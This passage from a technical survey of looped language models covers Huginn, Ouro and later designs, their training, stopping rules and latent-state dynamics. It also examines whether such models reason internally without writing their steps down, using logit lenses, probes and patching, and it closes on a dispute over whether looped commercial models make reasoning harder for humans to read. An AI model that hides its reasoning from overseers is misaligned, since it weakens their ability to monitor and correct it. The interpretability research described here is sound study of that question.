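Like the puzzle solvers, Huginn can run for a variable number of loops, but it is a general language model rather than a solver for one kind of problem. Geiping and colleagues trained it on 800 billion tokens, with an unusually large share of code and mathematics. It has 3.5 billion parameters and dates from early 2025, so its scores are low by today's standards. But its parameters are public, and other researchers have studied its loop closely.

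Those studies are relevant to whether a language model can reason without writing its reasoning down. Huginn would be reasoning this way if it computed an intermediate result inside the loop and then used that result to reach its answer. Better scores with more loops are consistent with this, but they could also come from gradually refining a single guess.

### From text to the next token

Huginn has eight layers: two opening layers, a core of four layers that it repeats, and two closing layers. It predicts the next token in five steps:

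1. The opening layers turn each token of the text into a vector, e, of 5,280 numbers.
2. The program fills a starting state of the same size, s(0), with random numbers.
3. The core takes in s and e together, reduces these 10,560 numbers to 5,280 with a learned matrix, and passes the result through its four layers. The output is the new s.
4. The core repeats step 3 until it has run r times.
5. The closing layers turn the last s into a probability for each possible next token.

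With r = 32, the model applies 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers for each token it writes.

Geiping and colleagues feed the input to the core again at each loop, an idea they took from the maze networks with recall, and they start from random states to encourage path independence. They also tried giving the core the loop number as an input, but found that the resulting models could not extrapolate.

Every token has its own latent state. The core can use the states of earlier tokens when it updates this state, but each token's loop starts from fresh random numbers. The computation for one token can therefore affect the next through the written text and through the stored results of earlier loops.

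### Training with a random number of loops

Each training step uses a random number of loops. The program draws τ from a normal distribution with mean log(32) − 1/8 and standard deviation 1/2, then draws from a Poisson distribution with mean e^τ and adds 1. This gives 33 loops on average, though most draws are lower and a few are much higher. In tests with small models, this distribution gave slightly better predictions than six alternatives, including a uniform one.

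Training backpropagates through only the last eight loops, so memory use stays the same no matter how many loops the program draws. The opening layers still learn because their output e enters each of those loops.

As with HRM's gradient shortcut, the justification for leaving the earlier loops out of backpropagation is that the state should be near a fixed point by the later loops. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* reports that leaving them out also helps to create fixed points. The paper's own models were trained with exactly five loops. With backpropagation through all five, running the model for 64 loops raised its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) by over 25%. With backpropagation through only the last two, the increase was at most 2%. A likely reason is that the block can no longer learn a special role for each loop, much as with progressive loss.

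A model trained with a loop may not learn to use it. Geiping and colleagues abandoned two training runs before the one that produced Huginn. In one, the state became nearly identical for every token. In the other, the core learned to ignore the incoming state, so the model predicted text equally well with 1 loop and with 32. The successful run used a lower learning rate and a different arrangement of normalization layers, which keep the numbers in the state at a steady scale.

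### Which tasks gain from more loops

The table shows accuracy in percent on multiple-choice tests. SciQ and the two ARC tests contain science questions, HellaSwag involves choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, and MMLU has exam questions from many subjects. Guessing would score 25% on each.

| Test | 1 loop | 4 loops | 8 loops | 16 loops | 32 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 47.1 | 80.0 | 92.1 | 93.9 | 93.5 |
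| ARC, easy set | 34.9 | 49.1 | 65.1 | 69.5 | 69.9 |
| HellaSwag | 29.3 | 43.5 | 58.5 | 64.7 | 65.2 |
| ARC, challenge set | 24.1 | 28.0 | 35.2 | 37.7 | 38.2 |
| MMLU | 23.6 | 23.4 | 25.3 | 31.3 | 31.4 |

SciQ is close to its peak after 8 loops, while MMLU doesn't rise clearly above chance until 16. Going from 16 loops to 32 adds less than one point on any of these tests. The first version of the paper greatly exaggerated the gain from those extra loops on HellaSwag by giving a score of 48.7% at 16, probably because it mixed two ways of scoring.

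On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, Huginn solves none with one loop and 34.8% with 32 when it writes out its working. The 32-loop score is 42.1% if the scoring is lenient about the format of the answer. Training beyond the first 180 billion tokens raised the 32-loop score from 9.0% to 34.8% but hardly changed the one-loop scores on hard tasks.

Geiping and colleagues also trained a model with the same number of parameters, on the same data, that runs its core only once. After 180 billion tokens, it solved 1.8% of GSM8K problems, compared with Huginn's 9.0% at the same stage. This shows that looping can improve performance without adding parameters. But training Huginn takes about as much computation as training an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters, and an ordinary model trained with that much computation might do better than Huginn.

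The number of loops before accuracy levels off also depends on the prompt. On the ARC challenge set, it is 8 to 12 if the prompt contains only the question, about 20 with one solved example, and about 32 with 25 to 50 examples. The model seems to need more loops to make use of more context.

Running Huginn for much longer neither harms its accuracy nor improves it further. On the ARC challenge set, accuracy was 37.9% with 32 loops and 37.4% with 1,024 loops, or 4,100 layers. Huginn thus avoids the collapse seen in some of the chess networks, but it doesn't benefit from thousands of extra iterations as the maze networks did when solving larger mazes. One reason may be that many questions depend on facts the model never learned, which more loops cannot supply. On OpenBookQA, a science test, adding a relevant fact to the prompt raised Huginn's accuracy from 38.2% to 49.2%. Seven of the nine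 ordinary models in the comparison gained less, between 5 and 9.4 points.

The later loops make very little difference on ordinary text. *Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026) reports that halving the number of loops increased Huginn's prediction error by 0.0018 nats per token, so the probability it gives to the correct token falls by about 0.2% of its value. This is an average, so a few tokens could still depend heavily on the later loops.

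### When to stop looping

Huginn had no training in when to stop, but a simple rule works reasonably well. After each loop, the closing layers compute the probabilities of the next token, and the program compares them with those from the loop before. It measures the difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p_new(i) · log(p_new(i) / p_old(i))

where the sum runs over all possible tokens i. The loop stops when D falls below 0.0005. Suppose there were only two possible tokens. If the probability of one of them rose from 69% to 70%, D would be 0.00024 and the loop would stop. If it rose from 68% to 70%, D would be 0.00093 and the loop would continue. Later tokens that need to consult a token that stopped early use its last available state.

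In a test of conversation, this rule lowered the average score only from 5.63 to 5.56, which is well within the margin of error. Geiping and colleagues compared several rules on GSM8K, using a version of Huginn that averages the parameters from late in training:

| Stop when | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|
| Never early | 46.6 |
| The latent state changes by less than 0.03 | 46.1 |
| D is below 0.00001 | 45.9 |
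| D is below 0.0005 | 44.4 |
| The most likely token has been stable for 10 loops | 41.9 |
| The most likely token has been stable for 5 loops | 26.5 |

The last row shows that Huginn often changes its prediction even after it has appeared stable for five loops. At least some of the later loops matter for mathematics, even if they hardly affect the average over ordinary text. The comparison omits the number of loops each rule used, so we can't tell which rule is most efficient.

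The rule based on D checks whether the prediction has stopped changing. The latent state may still be changing and, as with the residual, a stable answer may be wrong. The rule is also a poor measure of how much reasoning a question needs. On questions from MMLU, Huginn stopped earliest on high school mathematics and took 3.5 more loops on average for moral scenarios. A model may keep shifting between several acceptable ways to begin a sentence even when the question needs little reasoning.

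Geiping and colleagues also tried starting each token from the final state of the previous one instead of from noise, which saved one or two loops on average. *FlyingStart* (2026) casts doubt on this shortcut, finding that neighbouring tokens have different fixed points and that the previous token's final state is no closer to the next fixed point than random noise is. Its trained predictor chooses a better starting state, which uses 14% to 19% fewer layers than the best alternative at the same accuracy. Such savings are possible because Huginn is path independent.

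### The path of the latent state

Geiping and colleagues ran Huginn for 128 loops and measured how far each earlier state was from the last one. The states for different tokens in the same text settled at very different speeds, although training used the same number of loops for every token in a text. In one example, where a user asks an unsafe question, the state settled especially slowly on the word "wrong".

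Geiping and colleagues then plotted the paths along the six directions in which the states varied most. Many tokens had states that converged to a fixed point. Others, such as the token "3" in a GSM8K problem about a three-egg omelette, had states that circled without settling, which they call orbits. A few, including "wrong", had states that drifted steadily in one direction, which they call sliders.

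Huginn followed similar paths from different random starts, so the patterns depend on the text and the trained parameters. It is less clear what the patterns do. Geiping and colleagues suggest that orbits may resemble the periodic patterns that some ordinary transformers use for arithmetic, and that a slider could count loops, but they did not test either idea by altering the state. Some evidence also suggests that good answers don't require particular patterns. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* cites work in which looped transformers with the same design, training objective and accuracy settled into different kinds of motion.

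Orbits and sliders are also rare. Blayney and colleagues classified the path of every token in the GSM8K test questions under different system prompts, the instructions that come before the question.

| System prompt | Tokens that did not settle (%) | Questions with at least one such token (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| Short instruction about mathematics | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| Long description of Huginn's character | 0.14 | 2.81 |
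| Padding of the same length | 0.05 | 0.83 |

The original orbit plots used the long description as the prompt, so they show an unusually favourable case. The description's length explains only part of the effect, because padding of the same length produced fewer orbits.

These percentages depend on how the researchers define settling. They count a path as a fixed point if at least 90% of the states they compare have a cosine similarity of 0.95 or more with the final state. This allows an angle of up to 18 degrees, so a state that keeps moving in a small orbit can count as settled. Blayney and colleagues chose the thresholds by looking at plots and warn against relying on the exact figures, but tokens that didn't settle were rare under all the settings they tried. Even in the question with the largest orbit, each layer distributed its attention between tokens in much the same way from loop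 to loop.

Other measurements also indicate that Huginn usually converges. *BeNice! Closing Looping's Inference-Memory Gap via KV-Sharing* (2026) ran it on 1,000 long texts and found that both the relative change in the state and the change in attention shrank over the 32 loops. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* found that a later token can settle before an earlier one, and that a token's position in the text is only weakly related to how many loops it takes to settle.

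That paper also discusses a test in which later tokens can use only the final states of earlier tokens, not their states from earlier loops. Huginn's accuracy on GSM8K barely changed. Any intermediate results the model forms while looping on a token must therefore be either unnecessary for later tokens or available in that token's final state.

### Small steps that keep turning

Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025), in *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, measured the size of each update and also whether successive updates push in the same direction, which size alone does not show. They trained their own 12-layer model, much smaller than Huginn, and looped three parts of it separately: layer 4, layers 5 and 6 together, and layer 7. They took the random starts, the repeated input and the random loop counts from Huginn.

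Within each part of the model, the size of the change each loop made to the state fell quickly over the first five to ten loops. The changes from one part to the next were larger, which is where the two scales in the title come from. The cosine of the angle between successive updates settled at about 0.5 to 0.65 late in training. Pappone and colleagues describe the updates as increasingly orthogonal, but these values correspond to angles of 49 to 60 degrees, so each update still points partly in the same direction as the one before.

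The paper interprets the loops as small refinements along a spiral. This fits the idea that a loop adjusts a guess, but it doesn't rule out reasoning in steps. A small change to the state can have a large effect on the answer, and an average over many tokens of ordinary text could hide a few tokens where the loop does something more elaborate. The paper acknowledges that its evidence is observational and comes from a single small model.

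The study also proposes a stopping rule. It calculates an acceleration,

a(k) = ‖Δ(k) − Δ(k−1)‖

and stops when this is below a threshold for two loops in a row. Raising the threshold from 0.00001 to 0.01 cut the time per token from about 580 to 360 milliseconds without noticeably worse predictions. The rule based on D also preserved quality but was slower, because it has to compute the probabilities of all possible tokens after every loop. A rule based on the size of the update alone was fast but became much less accurate at high thresholds.

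The geometry does not fully explain this advantage. When two successive updates have the same length and a cosine of 0.5, their difference also has that length, so acceleration equals update size. Some of the benefit may come from requiring two low values in a row. Acceleration is also zero for a slider that drifts in a straight line at constant speed, so the rule would stop it while it was still moving.

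### Looking for unwritten steps

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, looked for intermediate results in Huginn's latent state. They gave the model short calculations such as 2 × 3 + 1 and used instructions and examples to make it answer without showing any working. If the model calculates in steps, the intermediate result, 6, should become prominent before the answer, 7.

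They read the state with two methods, the logit lens and the coda lens. The logit lens applies the model's final conversion from numbers to tokens directly to an intermediate state and ranks all tokens by predicted probability. The coda lens does the same after first passing the state through the two closing layers. They applied both lenses after each layer of the core, with the model running 16 loops.

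The two methods often disagreed about the same state. After the fourth layer of the core, the logit lens gave unrelated words such as "friendships" and "impulse", while the coda lens gave digits. After the first layer, the logit lens gave mostly digits and the coda lens gave words like "answer". Lu and colleagues therefore used the logit lens only after the third layer and the coda lens only after the fourth, where each gave sensible results.

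Lu and colleagues tracked 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly and for which the intermediate result and the answer were different single digits. Both digits rose quickly in the ranking during the first few loops, with the answer generally ahead. The intermediate result did not rise before the answer did. Around loop 6, the two swapped places in most examples, which Lu and colleagues suggest might mean that the model was revising its answer based on the intermediate result. They left this question for later work.

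This is evidence against a simple version of hidden reasoning, in which each loop performs one step and leaves a readable result. It is weaker evidence against other versions, because the model could do both steps within one four-layer loop or store the intermediate result in a form that neither lens can decode. The control was also weak. Lu and colleagues compared the two digits with the word "the", but any digit might rise in the ranking once the model predicts that the answer is a number. A digit with no part in the calculation would have been a better comparison. Huginn also solved only 19% of the wider set of calculations, so there may have been little successful reasoning to find.

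They then tested Huginn on GSM8K, again without written working:

| Loops | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 4 | 3.11 |
| 8 | 4.47 |
| 16 | 4.78 |
| 32 | 4.93 |
| 64 | 4.70 |
| 128 | 4.93 |
| 256 | 4.62 |

The test has 1,319 problems, so going from 4 loops to 32 yields about 24 more correct answers, and going from 8 to 32 yields only about six. Geiping and colleagues report that Huginn scores 24.9% under strict scoring and 38.1% under lenient scoring when it writes out its working. Looping clearly can't replace writing out the working in this model, but it is still necessary, since Huginn solved no problems with a single loop even when it showed its working.

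Depth may explain part of the gap. At 256 loops, Huginn applies 1,028 layers before it answers. Writing out a 100-token solution with 32 loops per token applies 13,200 layers in total, and each token becomes input for the next. Huginn also learned from a lot of written mathematics, so it had far more training in solving problems step by step in text than in answering immediately.

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reads more of the latent state with a newer probe, which uses several lenses, each suited to a different point in the loop. On the prompt "The capital city of the country famous for sushi is", the answer Tokyo is readable after two or three loops and stays in the state through all 16. Each lens works only for the one or two loops before the point it is designed for. Huginn evidently keeps the same content but represents it differently as it loops, which may be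 why a single fixed lens gives inconsistent results.

The answer to this question depends on two facts, that sushi is associated with Japan and that Tokyo is Japan's capital. Huginn has applied at most 14 layers by the end of the third loop, so it can apparently combine both facts early, without writing anything about Japan. The answers to harder questions become readable in later loops. However, a readable answer does not show how the model reached it, and Huginn might have learned a direct association between sushi and Tokyo instead of combining the two facts.

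Lu and colleagues suggest activation patching as a next step. A researcher would copy part of the latent state from a run on one question into a run on another and see how the answer changes. If replacing the part that represents Japan with one that represents France made Huginn answer Paris, that would be much stronger evidence that it uses the intermediate result.

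## Later looped language models: when extra loops help and when they harm

Huginn was trained with a random number of loops, and running it for 1,024 loops hardly changed its accuracy. Some later looped models solve harder problems when they run for more loops than in training, while others lose much of their accuracy within a few extra loops.

### Ouro: four loops through the whole model

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presented Ouro, a pair of looped language models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters. Both models loop their entire stack of layers, 24 in the smaller and 48 in the larger, and receive the input text only before the first loop. Both trained on 7.7 trillion tokens, almost ten times as many as Huginn.

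Training began with eight loops, but the loss spiked and the gradients oscillated. After 3 trillion tokens, the researchers cut the loops to four and kept them there. They suspect that backpropagating through eight loops amplified small disturbances. At the same point, they made the larger model by duplicating the 24 layers.

With four loops, the smaller model performs about as well as ordinary 4-billion-parameter models on most benchmarks, and the larger one about as well as 8-billion-parameter models. The models trained on different data, so looping may not explain the whole advantage. Small controlled experiments give clearer evidence. In these, models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter with or without looping, but looping helped them combine facts. In one task, models evaluated nested arithmetic expressions modulo 23 without writing out intermediate steps. On expressions of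 length 24, a model with three layers looped four times got 92.2% right, compared with 34.8% for a model with twelve separate layers.

### A learned rule for stopping early

Ouro can predict the next token after any loop, and a small gate decides when to stop. After loop t, the gate computes λ(t), the probability of stopping now if the model has not stopped already. The probability of stopping at exactly loop t is then

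p(t) = λ(t) · (1 − λ(1)) · (1 − λ(2)) · … · (1 − λ(t−1))

and the last loop gets whatever probability is left. For example, if the first three values of λ are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6, the stopping probabilities for the four loops are 0.10, 0.45, 0.27 and 0.18. The user sets a threshold, and the model stops at the first loop where the running total reaches it. A threshold of 0.5 would stop this example after two loops, and 0.8 would stop it after three.

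The gate first trains together with the rest of the model. For each token, training minimizes

Σ p(t) · ℓ(t) − β · H(p)

where ℓ(t) is the prediction error after loop t and H(p) is the entropy of the stopping probabilities, which is larger when they are more spread out. Without the entropy term, the gate would tend to choose the last loop every time. Later loops usually predict better, so training would shift probability towards them. They would then receive more of the training signal and improve further.

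In a second stage, Zhu and colleagues freeze the language model and train only the gate. Its target probability for continuing is

w = σ(50 · (I − 0.005))

where I is the amount by which the latest loop reduced the error on that token, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the loop reduced the error by 0.1, the target is 0.99. If the loop made no difference, the target is 0.44, so the gate learns to stop only slightly more often than not, and much depends on the threshold.

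On MMLU exam questions, this gate reached 66% with an average of 2.5 loops, compared with 67.35% for all four. With only the first stage of training, the gate reached about 64%. Stopping when the latent state changed by less than a set amount scored within 1 to 2 points of the fully trained gate at two to three loops. All these rules stop within the four loops Ouro was trained with, so they save computation but cannot help with a problem that needs a fifth.

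### Ouro beyond four loops

The table shows accuracy in percent. OlympiadBench contains problems from science and mathematics olympiads, and its columns are for versions of Ouro that the researchers fine-tuned to write out long solutions.

| Loops | MMLU, 1.4B | MMLU, 2.6B | OlympiadBench, 1.4B | OlympiadBench, 2.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.21 | 51.55 | 2.22 | 18.96 |
| 2 | 60.43 | 67.63 | 59.70 | 68.59 |
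| 3 | 66.71 | 73.57 | 70.67 | 75.56 |
| 4 | 67.45 | 74.60 | 71.55 | 76.44 |
| 5 | 66.64 | 74.43 | 72.30 | 71.85 |
| 6 | 65.77 | 73.79 | 69.48 | 69.19 |
| 8 | 64.49 | 72.24 | 66.81 | 39.26 |

Going from four loops to eight lowers both models' MMLU scores by only two or three points, but the larger model loses almost half its accuracy on OlympiadBench. Slightly worse predictions can do much more damage to written solutions, which require thousands of good predictions in a row, than to multiple-choice answers, which require only one.

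That doesn't explain why the smaller model holds up so much better. Part of the reason may be that its 24 layers ran for eight loops early in training, whereas the 48-layer stack never did.

Zhu and colleagues found that the models' responses to HEx-PHI, a collection of harmful requests, kept getting less harmful with more loops, even beyond four. They interpret this as better safety alignment, but a model whose answers are getting worse may also be less useful to someone with a harmful request.

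### Following longer chains than in training

Benchmarks like these don't show how many steps a question takes. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) trained small looped transformers on an artificial task where the number is known. The network learns single facts of the form "relation r leads from entity A to entity B". A question then gives a starting entity and a list of relations, and the network must name the final entity without writing anything in between. Each relation it follows is called a hop, so "the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*" takes two hops.

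Looping helps with this task because it makes the same facts available at every stage. An ordinary transformer may store a fact only in its early layers, where later layers can't use it for the second hop. Kohli and colleagues tested this with facts that the networks had seen individually but never as part of a longer chain. Ordinary networks of four and eight layers never learned to combine these facts, but a four-layer network looped twice began to do so.

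The experiments on longer chains used 200 entities and 10 relations. Training started with short chains and added another hop each time the network reached 95% accuracy on new examples of the current length. Some networks used the same number of loops throughout, and others used a random number between 2 and 8 for each batch. For the results in the last column of the table, all the networks trained on the same chains of up to 12 hops.

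| Loops in training | Longest chain learned in training (hops) | Longest chain with extra loops (hops) | Longest chain with extra loops after training on up to 12 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 13 | 17 | 14 |
| 8 | 16 | 24 | 19 |
| Random, 2 to 8 | at least 19 | more than 24 | 19 |

Every network struggled on chains longer than those in training when it ran only as many loops as it had trained with. Adding loops at test time fixed this, but only for networks trained with more than four loops.

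Training with random loop counts gave the best results when training could keep adding hops, but it only tied with training on eight fixed loops when both used the same data. Its advantage therefore seems to come from learning longer chains in training, not from extrapolating further. Kohli and colleagues conclude that the maximum number of loops in training determines how far a network can extrapolate, but their evidence is mixed. When they raised the maximum for random training from 8 to 12 and 16, the longest solvable chain did not consistently grow relative to the longest chain in training.

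Results were far more impressive on an earlier version of the task, where networks trained on up to 40 hops did well on 80. To see how, the researchers replaced parts of the latent state on a 60-hop question with parts from another question, and found that only the last few relations in the list had much effect on the answer. In that version, a relation could lead from several entities to the same one, so a short sequence of relations could nearly determine the answer regardless of what came before. The researchers then made every relation one-to-one, so that different starting entities always lead to different answers and the network has to use the entire list.

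Even on the corrected task, extra loops eventually stop helping. The network with random loop counts made no further gains on the longer chains after 15 loops. The researchers also measured how far the score of the correct entity exceeded that of its closest competitor. This margin rose to a peak and then fell on both short and long chains, though it fell more slowly in the network with random loop counts. Longer chains had lower peaks, so they had less margin to lose. Supplying the input again at every loop, which had worked well for mazes, did not solve the problem.

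These results also depend on initialization. Kohli and colleagues initialized each block to leave its state unchanged. When they used a standard random initialization instead, two of five runs with five loops stayed accurate as loops increased, but only one of those two also solved longer chains. The other three runs became less accurate as loops increased.

Huginn's stopping rule often ended the loop too early on this task, because the predicted probabilities can stay nearly constant while they are still spread across many answers. Kohli and colleagues got better results by also requiring the prediction to have low entropy before stopping.

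### Why the latent state drifts

Yang and colleagues traced this kind of deterioration to normalization, the step in a transformer that rescales the numbers in the state. They trained a single looped layer on four-digit addition with four loops, trying three kinds of normalization in four positions. The position of the normalization mattered much more than the kind.

A transformer layer computes a change and adds it to the incoming state. If the layer normalizes only the input to that calculation, nothing limits the sum, so the state keeps growing from loop to loop, and accuracy holds for a while before collapsing. If the layer normalizes the sum, the state stays bounded but soon settles at a value that gives wrong answers.

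Adding separate layers before and after the loop made little difference. Penalizing the change between successive states also made little difference, which is surprising because the penalty targets the residual directly. Training with random loop counts had a much larger effect. In networks that normalized only the input to each calculation, it preserved accuracy far beyond the trained range, though the state still drifted. It sometimes prevented the other networks from learning addition.

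Yang and colleagues wanted a state that settles on the right answer, so they looked for a condition that makes a fixed point stable. The Jacobian J at the fixed point describes what one loop does to a small disturbance, and the fixed point is stable if

ρ(J) < 1

where ρ(J), the spectral radius, is the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue of J. This allows a disturbance to grow temporarily. Suppose one loop turns the disturbance (a, b) into (0.5a + 10b, 0.5b). Starting from (0, 1), it becomes (10, 0.5), then (10, 0.25), then (7.5, 0.125), and eventually disappears. The spectral radius is 0.5, so the condition holds. The stricter requirement that the update be a contraction would rule out this example because of the first step.

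Their training method, STARS, combines random loop counts with a penalty on an estimate of the spectral radius. To get the estimate, it multiplies a random vector by J, rescales the result to length 1, multiplies by J again and measures the length. With only one round of rescaling, the estimate can be far off. In the example above, starting from (0, 1) gives about 1.0 when the true value is 0.5. Yang and colleagues argue that such errors average out over many examples. STARS also applies the penalty at whatever state the loop has reached, because finding the fixed point each time would take too long. The penalty therefore encourages stability but does not guarantee it.

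On addition, the network with STARS was 100% accurate at every loop count tested. The researchers then fine-tuned the smaller Ouro model on 400,000 mathematics problems. The table gives its average accuracy, in percent, on five mathematics tests.

| Version of Ouro-1.4B | 2 loops | 4 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.52 | 67.41 | 55.09 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 65.25 | 70.46 | 52.97 |
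| STARS | 66.90 | 74.18 | 65.55 |

With STARS, performance drops by 8.6 points between four and eight loops, instead of 17.5. The remaining drop is within the range the model was trained on, since its fine-tuning used between 1 and 16 loops, most often around five.

### Choosing the training depths and feeding in the text

STARS modifies a model that has already learned to work with four loops. Part II of *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, by Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), examines how to train a model so that its states settle from the start. A model trained only with five loops predicted text best at five and got sharply worse at other depths. When the loop count was instead drawn at random during training, as in Huginn, the model predicted well over the whole range but did slightly worse at five loops than the first model, because much of its training was at other depths.

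They compromise by learning how often to use each number of loops, from 1 to 64. Training raises the probability of loop counts at which the model predicts well. An entropy term keeps the choice varied, and a penalty keeps the average near five. The resulting model stays stable across depths and loses less accuracy at five loops than the model that uses Huginn's distribution.

Huang and colleagues also test convergence indirectly by letting later tokens use only the final states of earlier ones, which saves memory. The same method barely affected Huginn's accuracy. They prove that its predictions match the normal method's in the limit if the earlier tokens' results converge and the current token's update is a contraction. Their training favours these conditions but does not enforce them.

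In models with 1.6 billion parameters, the more efficient method reduced the fixed-depth model's accuracy on the GSM8K school mathematics test from 50.6% to 21.2%. With the same method, the model with learned loop counts scored 47.9% and the model with Huginn's distribution scored 47.6%. The learned version scored 36.5% without the entropy term, so variety in the loop counts matters more than learning the best ones. The learned distribution improved perplexity more consistently, by 0.7% to 1.8% over Huginn's.

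Huang and colleagues say that Ouro's states do not approach fixed points, citing a test in which its GSM8K accuracy collapsed when it stored only the last loop's results. Zhu and colleagues, however, report 78.85% with only the last loop's results and 78.92% with every loop's. In their test, they stored every loop's results for the question and only the last loop's for the tokens Ouro wrote. Storing only the last loop's results for the question too lowered accuracy by more than 10 points. The method evidently works for the tokens Ouro writes but not for the question, so the 78.85% score is not enough to show that Ouro's states have settled.

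The second change is in how the text enters each loop. Most designs add an encoded version of the text, q, to part of the old state, and the two can cancel if the old state points partly against q. For example, if q is (2, 0) and the carried-over state is (−1.5, 3), their sum is (0.5, 3), so the first number is only a quarter of its value in q. Huang and colleagues first remove the part of the state that lies along q, leaving (0, 3), and then add q to get (2, 3). They also shrink each number in the old state by a learned factor below 1. These steps keep the carried-over state from growing, but the layers that follow can still enlarge it, so convergence is not guaranteed.

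Compared with the strongest earlier method, this change lowered perplexity by 1.4% in the smallest model and 0.3% in the largest. The largest model's average accuracy on multiple-choice tests barely changed, from 59.22% to 59.26%, and its GSM8K accuracy fell from 52.9% to 51.7%. All measurements used five loops, so they do not show whether the change would help when a model runs for more than five.

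### Input injection as an anchor

Pethick (2026), in *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model*, gives a mathematical reason for supplying the text at every loop. Adding the encoded input u to the state before applying the block is equivalent to a method that the mathematician Benjamin Halpern published in 1967:

z ← βu + (1 − β)T(z)

Here z is a rescaled version of the latent state, T is the corresponding version of the block, and β is the weight of the input. Ordinary addition corresponds to β = 1/2. The input anchors the state by pulling it back at every loop.

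Suppose T can increase the distance between two states by at most a factor L. The whole update is a contraction if

L < 1/(1 − β)

With β = 1/2, this permits any L below 2, so T itself can push states apart and the loop will still converge. For models that simply add the input, however, this is equivalent to the usual contraction condition. Pethick defines T(z) as the original block applied to 2z, which doubles the factor, so an L below 2 for T means a factor below 1 for the original block.

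The anchor also changes where the loop ends up. For example, if T leaves any number from 3 to 5 unchanged and moves everything else to the nearer end of that range, then every number from 3 to 5 is a fixed point of T. With u = 1 and β = 1/2, the loop settles at 2, halfway between the input and the nearest fixed point, 3.

Pethick's remedy weakens the anchor gradually, using β = 1/log(k + 3) at update k, starting from k = 0. If T has a fixed point and never increases distances (L ≤ 1), the state converges to the fixed point nearest the input. In the example, this is 3 for u = 1 and 5 for u = 9, so the same T can give different answers to different inputs. However, convergence is slow. Starting from u = 1, the state reaches 2.43 after 32 updates and only 2.71 after 1,000.

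The same analysis helps explain why models can train by backpropagating through only the last few loops. In a contraction, the influence of an earlier loop shrinks by a constant factor with each later loop, so leaving out the earlier loops causes little error. With the weakening anchor, the number of loops training must include grows slowly with the total number of loops.

Standard transformer layers do not meet these conditions automatically. Adding a layer's output to its input can increase distances even when the layer alone would not. Pethick proposes taking a weighted average of the input and output instead, along with limiting the size of the weights, and derives an optimizer called Sparrow from those limits. In small looped models trained on Shakespeare's text one character at a time, Sparrow lowered final validation loss by 0.012 to 0.027 compared with Muon, an existing optimizer.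 Those models kept β at 1/2, so the result supports Sparrow but does not test the weakening anchor.

### What a looped transformer computes at each loop

Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, studied what the loops do on the way to an answer, which conditions for convergence do not show. Their prompt lists the links of a ring of 16 numbered nodes in random order, then asks which node is a given number of hops from a starting node. In one example, four hops from node 3 lead through 11, 6 and 2 to 9. Training scores only the final output, but the researchers know every node along the way, so they can check what the loops do against the correct path.

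Looping made the task easier to learn but was not necessary. A block of four layers looped eight times learned it in all five training runs. An ordinary network with 32 separate layers failed in all five at the same learning rate but succeeded in four at a lower rate.

The researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict each node from the latent state, and applied them after every layer. The table shows the results for eight-hop questions.

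| Layers × loops | When the intermediate nodes become readable |
|---|---|
| 2 × 16 | About one hop per loop in two of three runs, with the answer readable by loop 12 |
| 4 × 8 | Roughly one hop per loop, but about two loops for the first hop and later two hops in one loop |
| 8 × 4 | Several hops within a single loop, with the answer readable in the fourth |

The number of hops per loop is therefore not fixed. The network spreads the hops over the loops available in training, and once it reaches the answer, it adds no more hops in the remaining loops. By contrast, on four-hop questions, probes of the ordinary 32-layer network found almost nothing in the first 25 layers and then all the nodes within the next few.

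Even if a node can be read from the latent state, the network might not use it in the calculation. To check this, Sesodia and colleagues ran the 4 × 8 network on two questions about the same ring with different starting nodes. Partway through, they copied the latent state at the positions where the network produces its answer from one run into the other. When they copied it after the second loop, two of three networks always answered the question the state had come from. The third did so when they copied it after the sixth loop. This kind of causal evidence was missing for Huginn.

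However, the copied state may contain more than the current node. When the state came from a question about a different ring, only one of five networks continued from the copied node along the new ring's links. The other four may have already stored something about the route ahead.

These results also make the negative findings about Huginn less conclusive. Lu and colleagues looked for intermediate results in Huginn with fixed lenses, which can miss results that are present and useful. In the 4 × 8 network, one of those lenses detected every hop in only one training run, while probes detected every hop in most runs.

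### Improvement, plateau and degradation

Extra loops can keep improving a model's answers, leave them unchanged or make them worse, and the effect can vary by task even for a single model. The larger Ouro base model scored 79.56% on HellaSwag with four loops and 79.50% with eight, while the version fine-tuned for written reasoning lost almost half its score on OlympiadBench.

Degradation is the same overthinking seen earlier in the maze and chess networks. Random loop counts, truncated backpropagation and penalties on instability all reduce it but do not necessarily eliminate it, as the STARS version of Ouro still degrades.

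At a stable plateau, extra loops neither help nor harm. Huginn reaches one, as does the STARS network for addition. The largest model that Huang and colleagues trained with learned loop counts did best on GSM8K at six loops, even though its training allowed up to 64. Stability is enough to produce a plateau. Some networks, such as Attractor Models, perform almost as well when most of the loop is removed after training.

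Extra loops keep improving results only if they carry out steps that the earlier loops did not reach. The clearest case here is the longer chains of Kohli and colleagues, and even there the improvement stopped after a certain number of loops. The best way to detect such improvement is to group problems by the number of steps they need and check whether the problems that need more steps become solvable as loops are added.

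Sesodia and colleagues did not run their networks beyond the trained number of loops. A network that fits several hops into each loop might complete more hops if given more loops, or it might have learned a schedule that ends at the last trained loop. Their design also gives the block a separate learned signal for each loop number, so a network trained with only eight loops has no learned signal for a ninth.

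## Looped models in public use

Looping reached commercial language models in 2026. Z.ai and Thinking Machines Lab have both described their designs, which run the looped layers two or three times, the same number for every token. OpenAI has not published the design of GPT-6 Astra, but a news report that the model uses looping started a dispute about whether AI companies are making their models' reasoning harder to read.

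### GLM-5.4 and Inkling 2 Mini

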